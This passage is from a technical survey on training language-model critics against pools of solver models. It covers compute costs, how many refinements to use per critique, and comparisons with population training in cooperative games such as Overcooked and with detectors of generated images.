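The usual remedy is to keep a share of old answers in the training data, much as game-playing systems keep past opponents to practise against. The share has to be large enough. In the example, a critic that can't tell the versions apart keeps recommending local fixes only if more than 27% of the training data comes from the weak version. It then helps the current version less.

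Stored answers preserve the old solver's mistakes but not its role as reviser. If the current solver revises them, the critic still learns what kind of advice the current solver can use. In the example, rewrites would still succeed 80% of the time however many old answers the trainer included. A strong solver may also fix its predecessor's simple mistakes regardless of the critique, which produces silent groups. To preserve the critic's skill with weaker revisers, the trainer would have to have old checkpoints write the refinements.

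Verifiers avoid this difficulty if their labels don't depend on a reviser. The adversarial verifier's training data is half correct steps and half wrong steps, with the wrong steps drawn from the current generator and past ones. Juneja and colleagues included the past generators to prevent forgetting, but they did not train a verifier without them, so the benefit is unknown. They also don't give the proportions of wrong steps from current and past generators. If a trainer drew the wrong steps equally from ten generators, the newest would supply only 5% of all the data. Reserving half of the wrong steps for the newest would raise its share to 25% and leave each of the other nine with just under 3%.

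The other methods deal with old answers differently. Mirror-Critique trains its verifier after the solver has finished, on attempts from the whole run, so no version's mistakes have to come last in its training. ECHO uses only current attempts. Kim and colleagues use different prompts in each round and leave the reuse of earlier feedback to future work. DynamicRubric reuses the same ranked answers in every update to keep the criteria pointing in the right direction, but those answers don't come from earlier versions of the solver. None of these studies tested whether the final critic or evaluator could still handle the first solver's mistakes.

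### From one solver's history to other solvers

Versions of one solver share a base model and usually the same training problems, so they are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge. A solver that has never learned a technique won't make the mistakes of one that half knows it. Earlier versions don't necessarily add useful variety. When Yuan and colleagues replaced half of a verifier's training answers with answers from the base version of the same solver, the verifier's average result fell slightly.

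As a solver trains, its mistakes can become subtler and it can get better at revising, so a critic trained alongside it is exposed to a range of ability. A critic trained only with the finished solver would miss the early crude mistakes and clumsy revisions, which may be where a weaker, unfamiliar solver needs help.

DynamicRubric offers some evidence that judgement learned from one solver extends to other models' answers. Across six benchmarks of existing answers with known preferences, an untrained Qwen3-8B evaluator picked the preferred answer 37.8% of the time on average. Training it only to separate its own solver's answers raised this to 56.9%, and adding the ranked list raised it to 58.1%. But much of the improvement may come from fewer ties, which the benchmarks count as mistakes. The untrained evaluator must have given many ties, because it scored 36.4% on JudgeBench, which compares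 answers in pairs, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Rewarding the evaluator for separating answers directly reduces ties.

Juneja and colleagues also used the finished adversarial verifier's scores as part of the reward when training an unrelated solver, Gemma-3-12B, with GRPO. The solver reached 58.6% on JEEBench, compared with 51.6% when ReST-MCTS supplied the scores and 48.2% when the reward depended only on the final answer. A verifier trained on a wide enough range of errors may therefore not need retraining to keep up with every solver it scores.

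No such result exists for advice. Li and colleagues tested ECHO's critic only with the solver it trained alongside, and Kim and colleagues likewise tested the critic from their alternating rounds only with its own solver. To find out whether training alongside a changing solver makes a critic more useful to other solvers, a researcher could train one critic that way, a second with only the final version of the same solver, and a third with several unrelated solvers, using the same number of refinements for each. On an unfamiliar solver, the first critic's lead over the second would measure the value of training with the solver's earlier versions, and the gap between the first and third would show how well those versions can replace a pool.

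## What a pool costs in compute

Two critics given the same number of refinements can use different amounts of compute. A solver with 72 billion parameters needs about ten times as many operations to write a refinement as one with 7 billion, so a mixed pool can use several times as much compute as a single small solver.

### One training step

Each step has costs for the first answer, the critiques, the refinements, the checking and the critic's update. A common approximation for writing text is

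operations = 2 × parameters × tokens written,

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Updating the critic costs about three times as much per token, since training also has to work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change.

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter solver writes a first answer of 1,000 tokens. A critic of the same size writes four critiques of 500 tokens each, and the solver writes five refinements of 1,000 tokens for each critique. The critiques take 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2,000 = 2.8 × 10¹³ operations. The refinements take 2.8 × 10¹⁴, ten times as many. The table compares this solver with a pool of models with 1.5, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Its figures are in trillions of operations and exclude checking.

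| Part of the step | 7B solver | One solver drawn from the pool (average) | All four solvers revise every critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 14 | 56 | 56 |
| Critiques | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Refinements | 280 | 1,125 | 4,500 |
| Critic's update | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Total | 406 | 1,293 | 4,668 |

Drawing one solver per step multiplies refinement compute by about 4, and having all four solvers revise every critique multiplies it by about 16. Total compute rises less, by factors of 3.2 and 11.5, because the critic's compute stays the same. The largest solver accounts for 64% of refinement compute in both cases and the smallest for about 1%.

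The approximation leaves out the compute for processing input tokens. If the problem has 200 tokens, the solver processes 1,700 input tokens before each refinement, which is more than it writes. With the 7B solver, this adds 476 trillion operations, or 95 trillion if the software processes each critique's prompt once and reuses the result for all five refinements. The critic's update also processes the problem and the answer alongside each critique, which raises the update's compute from 84 to 286 trillion operations. With a small solver, the update can take as much compute as writing the refinements.

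Total parameter count can also be a poor guide to compute. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, one of the coding agents mentioned earlier, uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, so it needs the compute of a small model but the memory of a large one. Output length matters as much as model size. A 7B solver that reasons for 10,000 tokens uses more than twice as much compute as a 32B solver that writes 1,000.

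### More solvers on the same budget

Drawing each solver from a pool of four 7B models by different developers takes almost no more compute than using a single 7B model, but mixing model sizes can take much more. The compute needed for 8,000 first answers and their refinements with the 7B solver is enough for about 2,500 with one solver drawn from the mixed-size pool, and about 700 if all four solvers revise the answer after every critique.

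A trainer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more solvers per critique, more problems and more refinements. Here are four ways to use 160,000 refinements from the mixed pool, with four critiques of each first answer:

| First answers | Solvers revising each critique | Refinements per solver | Operations (10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 | 5 | 10.3 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 1 | 15.7 |
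| 10,000 | 4 | 1 | 10.7 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 9.3 |

Training the critic on 40,000 first answers takes about 50% more compute than training it on 8,000, because it has to write and train on five times as many critiques. Having every solver revise every critique makes the rewards comparable across solvers, but with five refinements each, the critic has only 2,000 first answers to learn from.

The alternative to a pool is to train a matched critic for each solver, which also requires revisions. Kim and colleagues trained each of their matched writing critics on 6,000 prompts, with four critiques per text and one revision per critique, or 24,000 revisions in one pass. Four such critics would need 96,000. A pooled critic takes less compute if it learns enough from fewer than 96,000 revisions, and a fifth solver would add nothing to its training compute.

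### What RCO and other methods used

Yu and colleagues collected 160,000 refinements for each RCO critic (8,000 first answers × 4 critiques × 5 refinements). Each refinement required two judgments, or 320,000 per critic. Across the five starting models, the project took 800,000 refinements and 1.6 million judgments.

Judging probably took more compute than writing the refinements. The solvers average 24.5 billion parameters, while the judge has 72 billion and reads both the first answer and the refinement twice. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. If the two answers are equally long, judging therefore takes about 4 × 72 / 24.5 ≈ 12 times as many operations as writing the refinements. The difference in time is smaller because GPUs read tokens faster than they write them.

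A smaller judge would avoid most of this computation, but it has to be reasonably accurate. Yu and colleagues tried several judges when training the critic built from Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 preferred the refinement to the first answer 84.3% of the time when the critic was trained with the 72B judge, 83.9% with an 8B judge, 83.6% with a 7B reward model and 82.6% with the critic's own starting model as judge. The share was only 77.5% with PairRM, a ranking model that did little better than chance on a standard test of preferences, compared with 75.8% for the untrained critic.

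Training the 7B critic took 6.0 hours on four H800 GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. The three 13B critics each took 16.4 to 17 hours on six GPUs, or about 100 GPU-hours. Yu and colleagues list these as training times, so these times probably don't include generating and judging the refinements.

Other methods use very different amounts of compute. Xi and colleagues trained their critics on eight A800 GPUs for 500 steps in each of two stages. Xie and colleagues' settings for CTRL, with 32 revisions for each of 18,820 problems, imply about 600,000 revisions per pass and 1.2 million over two passes, many more than RCO's settings do. A 32B solver wrote all of these revisions, though CTRL used tests instead of a judge model.

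### How many refinements per critique

Fewer refinements make the reward noisier. Suppose one critique leads to a right answer 60% of the time and another 40%. With one refinement each, the better critique gets the higher reward 36% of the time and the worse one 16%, and they tie in the other 48% of cases. With five refinements each, the figures are 63%, 17% and 20%. In general, with M refinements per critique,

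variance of the reward = B + W/M,

where B is the variance of the critiques' true success rates and W is the average of p(1 − p) over those rates. Here B is 0.01 and W is 0.24. Real differences between the critiques therefore account for 4% of the variance with one refinement and 17% with five.

However, the same compute could go to more critiques, which also averages out noise. Let a be the cost of adding a critique, including its share of the first answer and of the update, and r the cost of a refinement. If the critiques are treated as independent samples, the noise for a given budget is lowest when

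M = √((W/B) × (a/r)).

In the example, this gives about 15 refinements per critique with the 1.5B solver, 7 with the 7B solver and 3 with the 72B solver. The number should therefore vary with the solver. If a refinement uses 20 times as much compute as a critique, as it might for an agent that works for many steps, the best number is about 1. This may be why Polezhaev and colleagues found that one continuation per critique worked about as well as five.

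*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar rule for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trains on scores for its own answers. If every answer takes the same compute and reading prompts takes none, its bound implies that compute is better spent on more prompts than on more answers per prompt. If reading a prompt takes a lot of compute, the best number of answers per prompt grows with the 2/3 power of the ratio between the compute needed to read a prompt and the compute needed to write an answer, so an eightfold rise in that ratio calls for four times as many answers per prompt.

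Yu and colleagues tested smaller samples with two of their starting models. The smallest setting, with two critiques per answer and one refinement per critique, needs 16,000 refinements and 32,000 judgments, a tenth of the full number of each. Results got slightly but consistently worse as the samples shrank, but RCO still did better at every setting than training on preferences between critiques.

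The number of critiques per answer is a separate choice that sets the size of the group GRPO compares. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2026) studied group size for solvers that train on their own answers, using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours. The best size grew with the budget and then levelled off. It reached 512 on problems that the starting model solved 30–60% of the time, and levelled off earlier on problems that it almost never solved. CTRL uses groups of eight, the smallest size tested in that study.

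Cheng and colleagues also found that training on one problem can undo progress on another, and that sampling more attempts per problem spreads progress more evenly. A critic trained on a pool might likewise improve on one solver's answers while getting worse on another's. Sampling more critiques per answer could reduce this, but Cheng and colleagues did not test critics or solver pools.

### Memory, waiting and prices

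At two bytes per parameter, the four solvers in the example take up 225 GB of memory, compared with 14 GB for the 7B solver alone. They need at least three 80 GB GPUs, not counting the critic or any working memory. A trainer can load one solver at a time instead, but then has to collect a large batch of refinements from each solver before switching, and the critic trains on one solver for longer stretches.

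When several solvers revise their answers using the same critique, the training step can't finish until the slowest solver does. If four solvers on equally large sets of GPUs take 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds, the GPUs are busy only 44% of the time. Giving the large solvers more GPUs helps. Letting the fast solvers start on the next batch also helps, but some critiques in that batch then come from a slightly older version of the critic.

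The wait is longer with agents. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) puts a single attempt at a software task at tens of minutes. At 20 minutes each, the 20 refinements in the example would take almost seven hours one after another, or 20 minutes with 20 copies of the software environment running at once.

Buying refinements through an API avoids the memory problem, but providers charge for tokens read as well as written. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, 160,000 refinements of the length in the example would cost about $1,070, a quarter of it for reading. Some providers restrict using their models' outputs to train other models. A provider may also withdraw or change a model partway through a run, which makes the run impossible to repeat.

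### Ways to reduce the cost

Storing first answers saves little compute, since generating them accounts for only 3–4% of the operations in the example when one solver revises each critique. Storing them also has little downside as long as the solvers stay fixed, though a critic that sees the same answers repeatedly may overfit to them.

Storing the refinements as well makes a pool much easier to run. RCO generates all its critiques with the starting model and then trains on them for five passes, so the solvers can run one after another and training doesn't have to wait for them. But the critic is never trained on the solvers' responses to the new critiques it learns to write.

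A trainer can also train critics without refinements. Gandhi and colleagues trained their coding critics on comments and preferences from Claude Opus 4.6, so the compute goes to running a strong teacher instead of generating revisions. The training then contains no evidence of whether a solver can carry out the advice.

In Xi and colleagues' experiments, only the second stage of reinforcement learning needs refinements. Their 3B solver scored 44.2% on MATH with the supervised critic, 45.9% after the first stage and 48.6% after the second. Stopping after the first stage would have avoided the refinements but lost 2.7 points, more than half of what reinforcement learning added. Some of that loss may come from the shorter training, because the second stage also doubled the number of steps.

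Using small solvers for most steps saves less compute than it seems to. To keep the solvers equally weighted in the objective, the trainer has to give more weight to each update from a rarely used solver, which adds noise. If rewards are equally noisy for all solvers, it is most efficient to draw each one in proportion to 1/√(compute per refinement). In the example, the shares are 55%, 25%, 12% and 8%, from the smallest solver to the largest. The average refinement then takes 57% less compute, but the extra noise means more steps are needed, so the net saving is 28%. Without the extra weighting, the saving is larger, but the critic learns mainly what helps weak solvers.

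The most ambitious way to reduce compute is to predict what a solver would do instead of running it. Wolf and colleagues did this when training a generator, a model that writes tasks. They wanted tasks that a given solver solves one to three times in eight attempts. They ran the solver on a collection of tasks, then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from a frozen model's internal activations whether a task met this criterion. They used the probe's score as the generator's reward.

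Using the probe raised the share of programming puzzles suitable for a 3B solver from 10.1% to 20.0%, and the researchers count 22,592 solver attempts for this method. When they instead ran the solver on every new task during training, the share was 14.0%, and they count 53,664 attempts.

The first figure is probably too low. It equals eight attempts at each of 2,824 tasks, which is 80% of the balanced set of 3,530 tasks used to build the probe. Wolf and colleagues balanced this set by discarding unsuitable tasks, which they could identify only by running the solver on them. If the untrained generator produced suitable tasks at its usual rate, finding the 1,765 suitable tasks in the set would have taken about 93,000 attempts. The probe may therefore save attempts only if the trainer reuses it for several runs.

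The probe also made the tasks less varied. The share of puzzles on the most common topic rose from 32% to 74%, as sorting became dominant. The probe's balanced accuracy was only 65%, where guessing would give 50%, so the generator could exploit its many errors.

In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to propose changes to machine learning programs, but run only some of the changed programs to check for improvement. A predictor judges whether each change will help. If the predictor is confident, its judgment determines the reward, and if it isn't, the researchers run the program. This allowed 2.75 times as many updates on the same budget for running programs. The predictor's two versions correctly classified changes as improvements, ties or losses only 61% and 63% of the time, so some of the confident rewards were probably wrong.

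A predictor used to train a critic would have to estimate whether a particular solver will correct its answer after reading a particular critique. Neither study tried this. With a pool, the predictor would also have to learn how the solvers differ in their use of critiques. If it learned only which critiques help on average, the critic would get the same reward for a given critique whichever solver received it, and would learn nothing from having several solvers.

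## How this compares with training against populations elsewhere

An agent that always plays a game with the same partner learns that partner's habits, and a critic trained with only one solver may likewise learn that solver's habits. Researchers have studied this problem for longer in games, where they have run some of the controlled comparisons that are missing for critics. But "population training" can mean three things, and only one of them resembles training a critic with a pool of solvers.

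### Three meanings of population training

The name "population-based training" comes from a method for tuning hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer usually chooses before training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train many copies of a model at once with different settings. Periodically, the method replaces the weights and settings of a poorly performing copy with those of a better one, changes the settings slightly and continues training. The developer keeps the best model at the end. The copies never work with or against each other, so the method doesn't give a model more varied partners. A developer could use it to set a critic's learning rate regardless of how many solvers the critic trains against.

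Training against a population can also mean training in a competitive league. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent playing only against itself can cycle through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. AlphaStar's main agents therefore also played saved past versions, most often the ones that beat them most. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or the league as a whole. The 12 agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players, and AlphaStar ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players.

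A smaller experiment tested the effect of training against past versions. An agent trained only against its current self was almost as strong as one that also trained against past versions (rated 1519 and 1540, respectively). But its win rate against its hardest past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents that kept training against past versions. A critic trained against one changing solver could likewise get worse at critiquing that solver's earlier versions.

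A critic and its solver both succeed when the refinement is right, whereas an opponent benefits from an agent's mistakes. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out that a shared goal changes what an agent can learn by practising with itself. In a competitive game, an agent gets more reward by finding a way to beat its current strategy, so it keeps meeting new strategies. In a cooperative game with several good solutions, a pair that has found one has no reason to try the others, so the agent can practise for billions of steps and learn only one way of working together.

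The third meaning, training one agent to cooperate with many partners, addresses this problem and is the one that resembles a solver pool.

### Fictitious Co-Play, step by step

Most of this research uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and get the same reward for making and serving soup. Two cooks who meet in a narrow passage can get past each other in two ways, and either works if both choose the same one. A cook who has always used one way with a regular partner may block a new partner who prefers the other.

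Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately, each by playing with a copy of itself. They differ only in their random starting weights, but can settle on different conventions.
2. Save each agent before any training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from useless to expert, for the price of training 32.
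3. Keep these partners fixed and train one new agent with partners drawn at random. Because the partners can't learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.
4. Test the new agent with partners it has never met.

The unfamiliar partners were an agent trained to imitate human players, a varied set of new self-play agents, and agents with random weights. Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people play with the agents. When paired with people, FCP scored higher than an agent trained only with itself, agents trained together as a group, and an agent trained with an imitation of human play. People also preferred it as a partner.

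The most useful result for a solver pool comes from changing which partners FCP trained with. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game. "Varied networks" means the partners also differed in neural network width and in whether they had memory.

| Partners in training | With the human imitator | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
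| Final versions, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three checkpoints (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three checkpoints, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Adding the weaker checkpoints more than doubled the score with the human imitator, but it also tripled the number of partners, so differences in skill may not explain the whole gain. Varying the networks helped only when there were no checkpoints, and part of that benefit may also have come from differences in skill, since a small network without memory probably plays worse. The last column is the least informative, because FCP had already trained with agents with random weights.

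Strouse and colleagues' recordings suggest why training with weak partners helped the FCP agent work with people. The human players stood still much of the time. FCP's untrained partners had also stood still, while an agent trained only with itself had seldom encountered this.

Each part of FCP has a counterpart in critic training:

| FCP | Solver pool | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32 separately trained agents | Solvers from several developers | The solvers already exist, but may share training data |
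| Untrained and half-trained checkpoints | Smaller solvers, or earlier versions of one solver | A solver has to be able to follow some advice |
| Fixed partners | Fixed solvers, as in CTRL and RCO | Little |
| One agent trained with all partners | One critic trained with the pool | A critic may act only once per attempt |
| Tests with new agents and people | Tests with held-out solvers | Critic studies have mostly tested stronger solvers |

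If the analogy holds, a pool should prioritize solvers of different abilities over solvers from different developers. The reachability gap also supports this, since solvers differ in how large a change they can carry out.

A solver can be too weak to be useful, however. When an Overcooked partner does nothing, the agent can still make the soup alone and learn from doing so. A critic can't write the refinement itself, so if the solver always fails, every critique gets the same reward and the critic learns nothing.

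### PopGen: pools of one to eight partners

In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) deliberately create varied partners. A language model describes many kinds of player, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, picks the best descriptions, and turns each into a short program that plays the game. A model watches the program play and judges whether it matches the description, and another suggests corrections if it doesn't.

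They then varied the number of distinct partners while keeping the amount of training fixed. Every pool had eight places, filled with copies of one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct partners. They repeated the experiment five times for each number, generating new partners each time, and tested the trained agents with four held-out partners.

Average reward rose by 34% when the fourth partner was added, then levelled off. Reward with the least compatible held-out partner changed more sharply, from about zero in every run with one or two distinct training partners to an average of as much as 39 with three or more. The measured variety of the pools, based on how different the descriptions were, also stopped growing after about four partners.

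The number four probably reflects this kitchen more than pools in general. Two of the held-out partners load onions but never serve, and the other two serve but never load onions. An agent therefore needs practice at both halves of the job, and a pool of one or two partners can easily leave one half out. If each new partner is equally likely to be a loader or a server, the chance that a pool contains only one type is 50% with two partners, 12.5% with four and 0.8% with eight, so the first few partners provide most of the benefit. With ten types, a pool of four would always miss at least six. Nobody knows how many types of solver there are that need different advice.

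Teiletche and colleagues also compared PopGen with earlier methods in four games, using pools of four partners for most methods. Agents trained with PopGen partners had the highest average reward in every game, though in Overcooked the results varied widely between partners. CoMeDi, the strongest earlier method in Overcooked, builds its pool by training each new partner to work badly with the existing ones.

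| Held-out partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 11 | 12 |
| Loads and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 150 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 |
| Waits for the soup and serves | 53 | 112 | 0 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 41 |

PopGen's lead comes almost entirely from one partner, and CoMeDi did at least about twice as well with both partners that serve. PopGen's advantage was more consistent in the other three games, where it did best with all 12 held-out partners. Someone testing a critic should report results for each held-out solver separately, since a critic's lead could also come mostly from one solver.

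FCP's zeros show how a pool can contain many agents but little variety. Its 12 partners here came from four training runs, each saved three times, whereas Strouse and colleagues had used 32 runs. Teiletche and colleagues recorded 20 such self-play agents and found that nearly all spent most of their time on onions, while serving rounded to 0% of every agent's subtasks. An agent trained with them had little reason to load onions, so it was useless to a partner that only serves. The comparison is therefore a weak test of FCP, because its partners had not learned the whole task.

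The same thing happened in a simpler game, where two agents must meet at one of four landmarks. Across five runs, four separately trained agents favoured an average of only 2.8 different landmarks, and in one run all four favoured the same one. Separate training did not guarantee different habits, even though the agents shared no data. Solvers trained on much of the same text could be even more alike.

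PopGen's sampling rule falls between the average and worst-case training described earlier. It ranks partners by the agent's recent reward with them and draws the difficult ones more often. With four partners, the hardest gets 40% of the games and the others get 30%, 20% and 10%. No partner can take over the training the way the worst task did when Ramesh and colleagues kept raising its weight. A critic's trainer could use the same rule but, as in worst-case training, should rank solvers by refinement gain instead of success rate.

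### When a more varied population did worse

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues got the opposite result in a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*. They built a population with quality-diversity optimisation, a search for solutions that are both good and different from one another. They described each Overcooked team by the number of onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in the pot. They divided each count into ten ranges, giving a grid of 1,000 cells, and searched for the best team to fill each cell.

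The researchers compared this population with four others (FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP) in six kitchens, training a new agent on each and testing it with unfamiliar partners. MEP rewards partners for acting differently from one another, TrajeDi rewards them for producing different sequences of play, and HSP gives each partner its own random preferences among the subtasks. In the table, higher numbers mean more variety or better coordination.

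| Population | Variety of skill | Variety of subtasks | Loss when the partner changes | Coordination with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality-diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population had the most varied behaviour and produced the worst coordination. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between variety of subtasks and coordination was −0.4, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlation is +0.2, and the most varied of the remaining four, HSP, produced the best coordination. But HSP had an advantage in the test, because a similar method had produced the test partners.

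So something about this particular population, rather than variety itself, may have caused the poor result. Its partners differed much less in skill than the others did, and FCP's results suggest that differences in skill matter a lot. The researchers also made all its agents by changing only the last layer of one trained agent's network, so the agents all processed what they saw in the same way. And the search rewarded filling any empty combination of counts, whether or not a real partner was likely to play that way. PopGen's language model, by contrast, selected its descriptions for quality, including realism and relevance to the game.

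The column on partner changes comes from a test of whether an agent adapts to its partner. The researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game and measured how much the reward fell. An agent that has worked out how its first partner plays should do worse for a while after the change. The agent trained with HSP lost 32.81 points, while the one trained with the quality-diversity population gained slightly and seems to have played much the same way with every partner.

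Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that this kind of adaptation predicts coordination better than variety does. The rank correlation was 0.7, but with only five populations, a random ordering would give a correlation at least that high about one time in nine.

The two studies are compatible if variety helps only up to a point. Teiletche and colleagues started with pools that left out whole roles, so each added partner made a gap less likely. Hedayatian and colleagues compared populations that were already varied, and the test partners may not have used the extra behaviours. A wide range of partners is also harder to tell apart, and an agent that can't distinguish them has to use one routine for all of them, like the critic in the earlier example that recommended local fixes to both weak and strong solvers.

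A researcher could run the same swap test on a critic that advises an agent over many steps. If replacing the solver halfway makes no difference, the critic is probably not adapting its advice, however many solvers it trained with.

### Varied tasks or varied partners

Jha and colleagues argue that varied tasks can do more for cooperation than varied partners. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), trains an agent only with itself, but each time in a new kitchen generated at random from about 10¹⁷ possibilities. An agent trained in one fixed kitchen can memorise a routine, such as walking to the third square from the left. Changing the kitchen forces it to learn more general habits, which may also work better with other partners.

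Every method trained for 3 billion steps, so CEC had no more practice than the others. Jha and colleagues tested it in the five standard kitchens, which they had left out of its training. Each FCP agent had trained with a pool of partners in one of those kitchens, yet CEC still coordinated better with new partners on average. FCP scored zero in 100 other new kitchens, but this is weak evidence about the effect of partners because each FCP agent had trained in only one kitchen.

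When eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens, CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T, a method that had trained in the same kitchens with a partner whose moves were partly random. People still rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it collided with them less often.

For a critic, a new problem corresponds to a new kitchen. SCRIT's results agree with those of Jha and colleagues, because narrowing the range of problems hurt its critic more than using a single solver did. But critics already train on thousands of problems, so even one trained with a single solver, such as CTRL's, is more like a CEC agent than like an agent trained in one kitchen. The question is therefore what a varied pool of solvers adds when the problems are already varied.

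Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six partners, each playing with copies of itself across many generated environments, and saved early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained one new agent with all these partners, also across many environments. The agent also had to predict the state of the game after the next move, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

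In one test game, two agents had to reach the same one of two goals. CEC did well when the goals were in new places and the partner was familiar. When the partner was also new, CEC scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners. Varying the places had not stopped each CEC agent from forming its own convention about which goal to choose. The agent trained with varied partners also beat CEC in the five standard Overcooked kitchens, in 100 new ones, and in games with 73 people.

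The new method differs from CEC in more than its training partners, however. Its prediction task also helped, since coordination got worse when Zhang and colleagues removed it. It also needs far more training. At 3 billion steps per agent, the six partners and the final agent take 21 billion steps in total, compared with 3 billion for one CEC agent. A solver pool would avoid most of this extra training because its members are already trained.

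The partners did not have to be unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each population acted in the same situation. Their own population scored 0.299 on average, slightly below FCP's 0.309 and well below CoMeDi's 0.429, yet the agent trained with it coordinated better.

Their agent also learned to recognise how skilled its partner was. A simple classifier could use the agent's internal state to predict, better than chance, whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the predictions improved as the game went on. The classifier did not do this with CEC's internal state. The agent also used the information to choose its actions. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was an expert, but made sure to finish one soup if the partner was a beginner.

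A critic trained with a mixed pool might learn to judge a solver's ability in the same way and adjust how much it asks for, especially if it advises the solver repeatedly.

### Image detectors trained on thousands of generators

Supervised learning offers a comparison on a much larger scale. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) trained detectors to tell real images from generated ones, using images from thousands of generators. Most of the generators were latent diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise from a compressed version of it. Park and Owens downloaded 4,763 of these models from a public website and took about 400 images from each. They tested the detectors on images from 21 generators not used in training.

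One experiment kept the total number of training images fixed and changed only the number of latent diffusion models that produced them. With 100,000 images, for example, ten generators would supply 10,000 each and a thousand would supply 100 each. Detection improved as the number of generators rose. The improvement was largest for generators that worked differently from all those in the training set, such as GANs, an older kind.

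This is surprising because many of the downloaded models were adaptations of one model, Stable Diffusion. Even these similar models helped the detector recognise images from quite different generators. A likely reason is that a detector trained on a few generators can rely on small traces they leave, for instance from how their developers resized or compressed the training images. With thousands of generators, it has to find signs that more of them share. Adding generators with different designs also improved the results significantly, so variety in design still mattered.

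A critic could rely on similar shortcuts, such as treating one solver's habitual phrases as a sign of error. But SCRIT found almost no benefit from using seven solvers instead of one, perhaps because seven were too few or because mathematical mistakes reveal less about their source than images do.

Park and Owens took only a few hundred images from most generators because more images from the same generator brought diminishing returns. Someone training a critic could try the same with the many fine-tuned language models that are free to download, collecting a few hundred answers from each. Generating all the refinements before training, as RCO does, would make this practical.

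But this experiment is only useful for choosing error sources. A generator never receives the detector's output or tries again, so a detector is closer to a verifier than to a critic.

### Where solvers differ from game partners

Solvers and critics already share a language, so a solver can usually make some sense of advice from any critic, whereas two Overcooked agents with different conventions may achieve nothing together. This may be why critics trained with one solver have generally remained partly useful to others. It also means that training against a pool has less room to help than it does in games, where the large gains come partly from preventing complete failures, which are rare among capable solvers.

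A trainer has less control over existing solvers than over partners built for the purpose. PopGen can generate another cook if none of its partners serves soup, but someone assembling a solver pool has to choose from the models that developers have released. A trainer could instead instruct one model to behave like several solvers, but different descriptions do not always produce different behavior, as Xu and colleagues found with their student models. Even PopGen's programs, after several rounds of correction, matched their descriptions in only 66% of games.

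The comparison with FCP also depends on the solvers staying fixed. In ECHO, the solver trains alongside the critic, which is closer to the agents that Strouse and colleagues trained together. Those agents scored lower than FCP with unfamiliar partners, including people, because partners that learn together tend to settle on the same way of playing. ECHO's critic could have the same weakness.

Solvers can also succeed without help, which makes the effect of a pool harder to measure. In PopGen's experiment, the reward with the hardest partner rose from about zero to as much as 39, a change large enough to see in five runs. The coding critics trained by Gandhi and colleagues differed by only 2.4 points when paired with the one solver that none of them had trained with. Repeating PopGen's experiment with solvers would require detecting differences of that size between pools of three, four and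 six.
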